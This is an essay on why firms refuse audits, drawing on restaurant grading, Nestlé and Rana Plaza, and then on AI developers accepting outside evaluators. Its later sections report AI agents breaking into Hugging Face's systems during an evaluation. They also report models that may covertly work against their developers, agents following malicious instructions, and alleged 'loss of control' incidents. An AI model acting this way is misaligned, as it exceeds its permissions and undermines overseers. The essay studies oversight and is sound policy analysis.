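Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a game. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or showed nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. If receivers had been fully sceptical, every sender with a number above 1 would have had a reason to show it.

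Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, but they hid more than the theory predicts because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders' stated beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses hid more. A company that refuses an audit may likewise correctly expect its audience to judge the refusal too generously.

Without repeated feedback, many receivers remained too trusting. Such feedback is rare in real markets. Customers seldom find out what a silent company was hiding, and when they do, the news usually concerns one firm. Critics who want silence to count against a company could therefore publish the record of past refusers, including those that turned out to have nothing to hide.

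### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurants' hygiene without notice, but customers didn't see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted for grade cards, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card after its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Each city in the county decided when, or whether, to make restaurants display the card, so for a time some restaurants had to post their grade and others didn't.

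Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used this difference to separate the effects of compulsory and voluntary disclosure. Inspection scores rose by 4.40 points where posting was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Regular inspection by an independent authority had given owners no commercial reason to clean up, because the findings stayed between the inspector and the restaurant.

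Mandatory posting affected restaurants' revenue more than their inspection scores. Where restaurants had to post their grade, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7 per cent at those with a B and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Where posting was voluntary, A restaurants gained only 3.3 per cent, and Jin and Leslie could not detect any difference between them and restaurants with a B, a C or no card. They suggest that news reports had stressed the mandatory rule, so customers assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet, and restaurants with a B could hide their grade without arousing suspicion.

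The small gap in scores may not show that voluntary disclosure works almost as well as compulsion, because owners in the voluntary cities could see that their city would probably require the cards soon, and most of those cities did within a year. The revenue figures make it more likely that owners were responding to the expected requirement, since customers in those cities weren't yet punishing anyone for a missing card. Jin and Leslie do not regard their results as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

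Some of the improvement was not real. After the change, scores clustered at exactly 90, most likely because inspectors overlooked violations to spare restaurants a B. Later evidence also casts doubt on Jin and Leslie's argument that kitchens had nonetheless become cleaner, which they based on a fall of about 20 per cent in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records from five years to more than twenty. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, and that illness was already falling from that peak. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

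In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline they had found relative to the rest of California as a whole, but acknowledged that it was insignificant relative to other Southern Californian counties. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved nearby restaurants too. That would explain the data only if the benefit had spread across county lines almost at once, which Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Publishing the grades still appears to have changed what customers did, but it is unclear whether it made them safer.

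### Good restaurants that refused a grade

Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, came closer to meeting the theory's conditions. From October 2011, inspectors on unannounced visits asked the manager, before starting, whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade that the county would post online. If the manager declined, the website showed "not participating" next to the inspection, so anyone could see the refusal. The grade was free.

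*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 58 per cent of restaurant inspections led to a posted grade, and that the share declined slightly over the first 18 months. The county published every violation whether or not it posted a grade, so Bederson and colleagues could work out the missing grades. They found that 49 per cent of the refusals would have earned an A, which means a customer who assumed that refusers were hiding something would have been wrong about half of them.

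Surprisingly, among restaurants that would have got an A, those with better reviews and cleaner histories were less likely to ask for a grade. Bederson and colleagues call this countersignaling. An already admired restaurant gains little from an A, and not asking for one sets it apart from middling places that are eager to prove themselves. The paper cites earlier research that found economics professors avoiding the title "Doctor" in their voicemail greetings.

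Prestige, as well as secrecy, can lead a company to refuse an audit. Economists have studied other reasons, including fear of lawsuits over the findings and worry that a firm that discloses once will have to do so every year, though Bederson and colleagues found no sign of the latter in Maricopa. A firm may also not know its own quality because it has never checked. An outsider can't tell from the refusal alone which of these reasons applies.

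Before a 1990 American law required nutrition labels, most low-fat salad dressings had them and most fattier ones did not, although the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. Bederson and colleagues observe that disclosure is typically incomplete until a government requires it or threatens to. If buyers' suspicion is too weak to make reluctant firms disclose, campaigners have to make refusal more damaging to those firms, as they tried to do with Nestlé.

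### Nestlé and its audit commission

In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a report by Mike Muller on how companies promoted infant formula in poor countries. Many mothers there mixed the powder with dirty water, or diluted it to make it last, and their babies fell ill. A Swiss group translated the report under a title that accused Nestlé of killing babies. Nestlé sued for libel and won in 1976, but the judge imposed only small fines and told the company to reconsider its advertising.

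American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé in July 1977. The company did not sell infant formula in the United States, so consumers gave up its coffee and chocolate instead, and the boycott spread to other countries. After a Senate hearing in 1978, the industry favoured taking the dispute to the World Health Organization. In May 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to one, with the United States against. The code, which is a recommendation to governments, rules out advertising formula to the public and giving mothers free samples, and makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their own marketing.

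Nestlé had supported taking the question to the WHO, so it could hardly dismiss the resulting code. Schimmelfennig would call this entrapment. In 1982 Nestlé issued instructions applying the code to its marketing in developing countries. It then set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission to monitor compliance with them. Edmund Muskie, a former American secretary of state, chaired the commission, whose members included doctors, academics and clergy.

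The commission had some influence. It published regular reports, handled complaints from the public, and pressed Nestlé to tighten its instructions. But Nestlé had created and funded it. It had no inspectors stationed in hospitals and shops, so it mainly learned of breaches that others had noticed, and it relied heavily on the company to explain them. Its access was somewhere between token and real. It could determine whether a particular complaint was justified, but not how common such breaches were.

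The organisers continued the boycott despite the commission until January 1984, when Nestlé agreed with them directly on the points still in dispute, including free supplies to hospitals, gifts to health workers and the warnings on labels. They monitored the company for several more months before calling the boycott off that October. Some American campaigners resumed it in 1988, saying that free formula was still reaching hospitals. The commission closed in 1991.

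Nestlé set up its audit commission after almost five years of boycott and within about a year of the WHO code. The timing suggests that the code mattered as well as the lost sales. Until 1981 the company could say that its critics had invented their own standard, but the code gave auditors a standard to check the company against. The boycott probably still made the matter urgent, because other formula makers faced the same code with less public anger and did not create a similar commission.

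### Rana Plaza and the two safety bodies

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, and managers had ordered the workers back in. Western brands already used private auditors in Bangladesh. Two European certification firms had audited working conditions at factories in the building, but neither had checked whether the structure was sound. Seven months earlier, a fire had killed more than 250 people at a Karachi garment factory that had been certified under a private labour standard a few weeks before.

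The brands had refused a stricter kind of audit before. At a meeting in Dhaka in 2011, labour groups proposed a binding agreement under which buyers would pay for independent inspections and help fund repairs. Bloomberg later reported, citing the minutes, that a Walmart representative had called such investments financially unfeasible. In 2012 PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed an agreement, but it needed four signatories to take effect and no other company signed.

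The Rana Plaza collapse changed this within three weeks. On 13 May H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, announced that it would sign what became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Inditex, which owns Zara, and several other large firms did the same that day. About forty companies had joined by the end of the month, and more than 200 eventually did. In Granovetter's terms, the photographs from Rana Plaza lowered the brands' thresholds for signing, and H&M's signature then gave the rest someone to follow. The collapse also had visible victims, which a missing inspection usually does not.

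Walmart, Gap and most other large American retailers did not sign the agreement. Gap said it would sign if the agreement limited its exposure to lawsuits, which it considered a greater danger in American courts than in European ones. Their refusal was not good evidence that their factories were worse. In the worked example, raising the cost of an audit from 10 to 20 moves the cutoff from 20 to 40 even when everyone interprets silence correctly, so a firm of quality 30 would accept under a legal system where an audit costs 10 and refuse under one where it costs 20.

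In July 2013 the American firms announced their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its members also paid for inspections, promised to stop buying from factories that would not make repairs, and offered loans. No union signed, and the board had company representatives and outsiders but no elected workers' representatives.

#### Access

The Accord and the Alliance gave engineers similar access. Both inspected the buildings, wiring and fire exits of their members' suppliers, and they agreed on broadly common technical standards. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and the Alliance several hundred. They differed mainly in who supervised the work. The Accord's steering committee had equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, and no single company could overrule the Accord's chief safety inspector. The Alliance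 answered to the firms whose suppliers it inspected.

#### Publication

The Accord published its findings factory by factory, listing the hazards and the state of each repair. The Alliance also published inspection reports, but outsiders found it harder to tell which repairs were late. For *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety in Bangladesh* (2016), labour groups used the Accord's records to look up factories that supplied members of both bodies. They found that many factories the Alliance described as on track still lacked safe exits or had unrepaired structural faults. These groups had witnessed the signing of the Accord and had an interest in its rival's failure, but they relied on public records that anyone could check. The records gave them something to compare with the Alliance's claims, as the whistleblower's copy of the Moscow laboratory's data had given sports investigators something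 to compare.

#### Repairs

By the time the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs, which shows that a body designed by holdouts can get a great deal of real work done. The Accord had reported about 85 per cent in the middle of that year, but the Alliance did not necessarily do better, since each body counted its own list of faults at its own factories, and many Accord factories had also missed their deadlines.

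Under the Accord, unions could also take a member company to binding arbitration if it failed to help its suppliers pay for repairs. They brought two cases in 2016, and one of the companies agreed to pay more than $2 million. The Alliance could suspend a factory, but it gave workers no comparable way to act against a brand.

Several US universities also put pressure on the American holdouts, telling firms that made clothes with their logos to sign the Accord or lose the licence. Like the pledge against Uzbek cotton, this deliberately closed a market to firms that refused. A few suppliers signed as a result, but university clothing was a small part of the largest firms' business.

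The Accord, a private agreement, had opened Bangladesh's factories to inspectors, but it needed the government's consent to stay. Factory owners and officials resented foreign inspectors who could ruin a supplier, and in 2020, after a long court case, the Accord handed its local work to a new council of factory owners, brands and unions.

### When the refuser designs the reviewer

Nestlé and the American retailers each rejected the terms their critics proposed, then created a body that met part of the demand. Neither body let critics make the decisions the companies feared most, which concerned how to interpret the code for Nestlé and legal liability for the retailers.

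Such a body appeals to a company, as silence does, because many customers will not look closely at who appointed the auditor, just as many of the laboratory players did not wonder why a number was missing. If half the audience treats all audits as equally good, a firm can get much of the reward of a strict audit at a fraction of the cost. Strict audits then earn honest firms less than they should, so fewer will pay for them.

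The best evidence that an audit's design matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show which mattered most.

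Five questions help to distinguish an independent reviewer from one that the company controls:

1. Who appoints the reviewers, and can the company dismiss them?
2. Who pays them, and could an unwelcome report cost them the next contract?
3. Who decides what they examine, by what standard, and when?
4. Did the company give up control over publication before anyone knew the result?
5. If the company ignores a bad finding, can anybody outside it do something about that?

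Company funding does not by itself make an audit unreliable. Brands funded the Accord, but their fees depended on how much they bought in Bangladesh, not on what the inspectors reported. Outside funding does not guarantee rigour either. The Los Angeles inspectors worked for the county, yet they seem to have rounded scores up to 90 out of sympathy for the owners. A distinguished chairman is even weaker evidence of rigour. Muskie's reputation made it unlikely that he would sign a false report, but it gave him no way to find out what was happening in a maternity ward.

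The fourth question is whether a company must commit to publishing an audit before it knows the result. A Maricopa manager had to decide whether to be graded before the inspection, and could not withdraw if it went badly. A company that commissions a private audit and then decides whether to release it can withhold the bad ones, so readers see only good results. Contracts between AI developers and their evaluators have to settle when the developer commits to publication.

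| Test | Nestlé's commission | The Alliance | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Nestlé set it up | Member companies | Companies and unions jointly, with a neutral chair |
| Payment | Nestlé | Member companies | Member companies, by volume of purchases |
| Subject and standard | Nestlé's instructions, based on the WHO code | Fire and building safety | Fire and building safety |
| Publication | Its own public reports | Inspection reports, with less detail on repairs | Reports and the state of repairs for each factory |
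| Outside enforcement | None, apart from a renewed boycott | None for workers | Binding arbitration |

Critics have to decide whether to accept a body that fails some of these tests. Rejecting it may leave them with nothing, and accepting it may take the pressure off before anything else changes. The Nestlé boycotters avoided this choice by treating the commission as a concession while continuing the boycott until they had terms of their own. In Bangladesh the rival body had to work beside a stricter one, which exposed its weaknesses and probably improved it.

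## Has pressure led AI developers to accept outside testing?

American AI companies promised outside testing before any law required it. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that their own staff and independent experts would test their models before release. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including the Chinese firm Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. They made a weaker promise on outside testing, agreeing to consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate".

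*Lab Behavior & Industry* later scored the sixteen White House signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 per cent, with 69 per cent for the first seven companies and about 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Companies averaged 62 per cent on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but only 34 per cent on giving outsiders a way to report flaws, where half scored zero. A developer that tested thoroughly but disclosed little would have scored badly. The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. Companies may mostly have promised what they were already doing, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties. OpenAI, which got full marks on both red teaming and reporting, had let outsiders test GPT-4 before it made its promises to the White House.

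Critics did use the promises to put pressure on developers. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the model's testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. A company that had promised outside testing only "as appropriate" could still make a respectable argument for refusing it, unlike the European governments that Schimmelfennig studied, which had run out of such arguments.

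### Nine developers graded from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies without needing their consent. The institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators. They used public documents and a questionnaire, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Answered the questionnaire |
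|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring openness to outside testing. Three of its six indicators cover outside scrutiny: independent review of the company's own evaluations, outside tests before release, and rewards for people who report security flaws. The other three cover internal tests, so a company could earn a fair grade with little outside scrutiny.

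Filling in a questionnaire is about the lightest review there is, and three of the four companies that didn't do it got an F overall. Not answering was mostly a bad sign, but Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 points without answering, almost the same as the 0.88 for Z.ai, which answered. The experts also had less evidence about the companies that didn't answer, which may have lowered those companies' grades.

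OpenAI came first on risk assessment partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers. Although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were letting in more testers, the experts also found that these companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop development if a model came close to a dangerous threshold.

The experts gave the Chinese developers little credit for their own efforts. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. A company in China must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public. These developers therefore accept external review, but their own government conducts it, mainly to control content, and foreigners can't see how thorough it is.

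Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders test the models without permission. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre downloaded several DeepSeek models and reported that agents built on the most secure of them were twelve times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek could dismiss this as a rival government's verdict. Open weights also don't help testers before release, and they don't show how the company trained the model or what it keeps for itself.

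### Europe's code and Meta's refusal

The European Union has written some of the promises into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A developer can show compliance by following the code of practice, whose safety chapter commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators. Signatories may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified.

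On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

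Signing the code is weak evidence that a company is careful, since Mistral signed all of it and came last in the institute's index. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The Act gave the European Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be nearly $5 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion. The Commission had also warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information. A state can keep inspectors away by staying out of a treaty, but Meta can avoid outside review in Europe only by keeping its models off the European market.

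In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The law does not require an audit, but a developer that used no outside evaluators has to disclose that.

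### The last large American developer outside federal testing

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements they had held since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that companies often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

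This is real access for the narrow question of what a model could do for an attacker, and few private evaluators get as much. However, officials who test a model in a classified setting can't publish what they learn, so the public has to trust the government instead of the company. The centre is also affected by politics. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days, and that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Congress has never given the centre a permanent legal basis, so an administration could close it.

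Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American frontier developers now took part in the scheme, but its five did not include Meta. Meta had published its own account of the subject, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, in April. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, reported that by late June the government was pressing Meta to join. Hale (2026), published the same day, has a quotation as its title, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, which suggests the two sides were already negotiating.

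It remains unclear whether Meta went on to sign with the centre, and on what terms, but it had several reasons to. Every comparable American company had already joined, and in Granovetter's model that is when a reluctant member joins. The demand came from Meta's own government, so refusing it would not have won the sympathy that refusing Brussels could. The administration had also given developers reason to fear harsher measures. In May, it was reportedly considering an executive order to make review before release compulsory. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of release, citing national security.

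### From a break-in to a promise

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let outsiders investigate this one incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit got two days on site, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all. They published their findings, but they didn't have time to read most of the evidence themselves, and acknowledged that the volume of records had forced them to give much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

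On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work within an AI company) and committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match him and spoke of "employee-like access".

The phrase had no settled meaning. Nine days later, researchers led by Jacob Charnock, whose earlier paper defined the three levels of access, tried to define it in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They argue that tests through an external interface miss risks that arise from how a developer uses its own models, and that evaluators working inside the company could study those risks under tighter security. They recommend starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether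 its models pursue the goals their developers intended. They also recommend continuous assessments, detailed reports published by the evaluators at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disagreements.

OpenAI published its own principles a day after that. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case includes its assumptions and whatever risk remains. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed the conditions they had set for themselves. The company would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

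On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. Meta signed fourteen months after refusing the European code. Like the code, the accord asked for an auditor, but Meta signed it at the request of the president of its own country, and no regulator could fine the company for failing to comply.

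In October Anthropic gave METR researchers access to its internal systems that Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes as employee-level. If that description is accurate, this is the deepest access any large developer has publicly granted to a private evaluator. Within a week, however, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. Real access also depends on how much METR can disclose of what it sees, which its published reports will show.

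### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with three non-profit or private evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and with Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots. Each assessor has its own question and terms.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
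| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions on request |
| Goodfire | What goes wrong inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
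| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour? | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw chains of thought and many transcripts | A report with redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

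The reinforcement learning in METR's row is training that rewards a model for results its developers want. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem. Assessors want to read it in raw form because a model may write there that it intends to deceive someone.

The time allowed is a clear improvement on the few days that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six weeks is about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, and four months is more than 80. Both exceed the European code's 20.

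Goodfire seems to have the deepest technical access, since it will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator doing this. But Goodfire is also the assessor whose work least resembles an external review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work, because Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

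#### What the assessors may say

OpenAI's publication terms for testers improved noticeably within a year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included their own results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement.

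The 2026 assessors can publish their terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out in detail. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the same freedom to explain an assessment's limits as essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

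A list of declined requests makes refusals visible, and Americans who visited Dimona had no such list to publish. Even with one, readers may have no way to check a conclusion. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because a developer's most capable system is often unreleased, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an AI system can do harm before its release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. The committee could act on them, but outsiders would not know whether it had.

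METR accepted a similar limit before the break-in. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies therefore gave this kind of access before any public crisis put pressure on them to do so.

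#### Who pays and who chooses

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside testers, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. METR has generally refused payment for evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. Apollo also offers companies its own monitoring tool, Watcher, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers.

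Refusing money doesn't remove the main source of dependence. An evaluator still needs access, and a developer can invite someone else next time. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully after researchers stopped plants from choosing their own auditors and made other changes. OpenAI chose all four assessors and must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce says OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary grounds, but Transluce can't show that OpenAI will use no others. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the field's independence and its science. Even a fully independent evaluator could reach a wrong conclusion if nobody has good methods for the question.

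OpenAI also influences which employees the assessors can talk to. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

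It matters who writes such a list. Suppose 200 employees work on a project and five of them know about a serious problem. If the assessors draw 40 names at random, they have about a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five. With ten names, the chance is about 23 per cent. But if a manager who knows about the problem writes the list, the chance could be zero however many names are on it. The assessors would have to guess whom to ask for, and the person who could tell them would have to notify OpenAI first.

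### Was the promise kept?

The November terms fall short of what Altman had described. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

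Mother Jones goes further and doubts that the assessments are independent at all, because OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and makes the final decision on much of their access. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But much of its evidence comes from the assessors' own published accounts of their terms, which anyone can check.

OpenAI argues in its defence that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The defence has some support, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.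 A company that has just had a security failure also has good reason to admit outsiders gradually, though neither point explains why Altman promised more in September.

#### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

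The three have since said they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors still had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

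Both accounts could be true. Employees can break a confidentiality rule while helping an investigation, and a company can enforce that rule for reasons unrelated to the investigation. Outsiders would need to know what information the three shared, and with whom, to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outside evaluators may hesitate to contact one. Keck and Sikkink's boomerang and embedded evaluation both depend on insiders who are willing to talk.

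### What moved the developers

The results so far are uneven. The table places them on the scale of access.

| Arrangement | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| Promises of 2023 and 2024 | No fixed place; each company decided how much testing to allow |
| Federal testing of five developers | Real for national-security risks, but the public can't see most of it |
| The Hugging Face investigation | Real for one incident, within six days |
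| METR at Anthropic | Real if METR can report what it finds |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Real for several narrow questions; token as a check on the whole company |
| Meta and federal testing | No access in June 2026; unclear since |
| Chinese developers | No known access for foreign testers before release |

Developers have acted on outside findings in at least one small case. In 2025 OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it estimated the worst uses criminals could make of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. It changed its method in response and recorded which recommendations it rejected and why.

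Several kinds of pressure acted at once, but the timing of these steps helps to separate their causes. European and Californian law can explain why developers use outside testers before a release and disclose that they did. Neither requires a company to give evaluators desks, and Anthropic's pledge went well beyond both.

The break-in at Hugging Face best explains why OpenAI let investigators see its internal records that summer. Like the collapse of Rana Plaza, it gave critics an event to point to instead of a forecast. But it doesn't explain the wording of Altman's promise, which came two months later, on the same day as Amodei's. No law changed that day. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had just made the offer and OpenAI didn't want to look worse than its closest rival, which is the kind of norm-based pressure Goodman and Jinks describe. Altman may also have hoped that voluntary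 steps would head off compulsory ones, since breaking a promise would do OpenAI less harm than a federal licence would.

The state became more prominent as developers' promises turned into contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, and interprets this as an admission that political pressure had forced it to accept them. thezvi instead notes that the same sentence mentions the accord but not Altman's pledge, which suggests to him that OpenAI wants critics to judge it by the accord, the weaker of the two commitments.

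California's lawsuit probably played a smaller part. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Transluce had already dated its announcement 13 November, so the filing probably came too late to produce the agreements, though OpenAI may have known that a lawsuit was likely.

There is little sign that customers forced any developer to accept a review. The Pentagon pressed hardest in public, and it wanted fewer restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware, it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Ordinary users can't easily punish a developer for weak auditing, because most of them don't know which companies admit auditors. In the Nestlé boycott, by contrast, campaigners gave consumers a single company to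 avoid.

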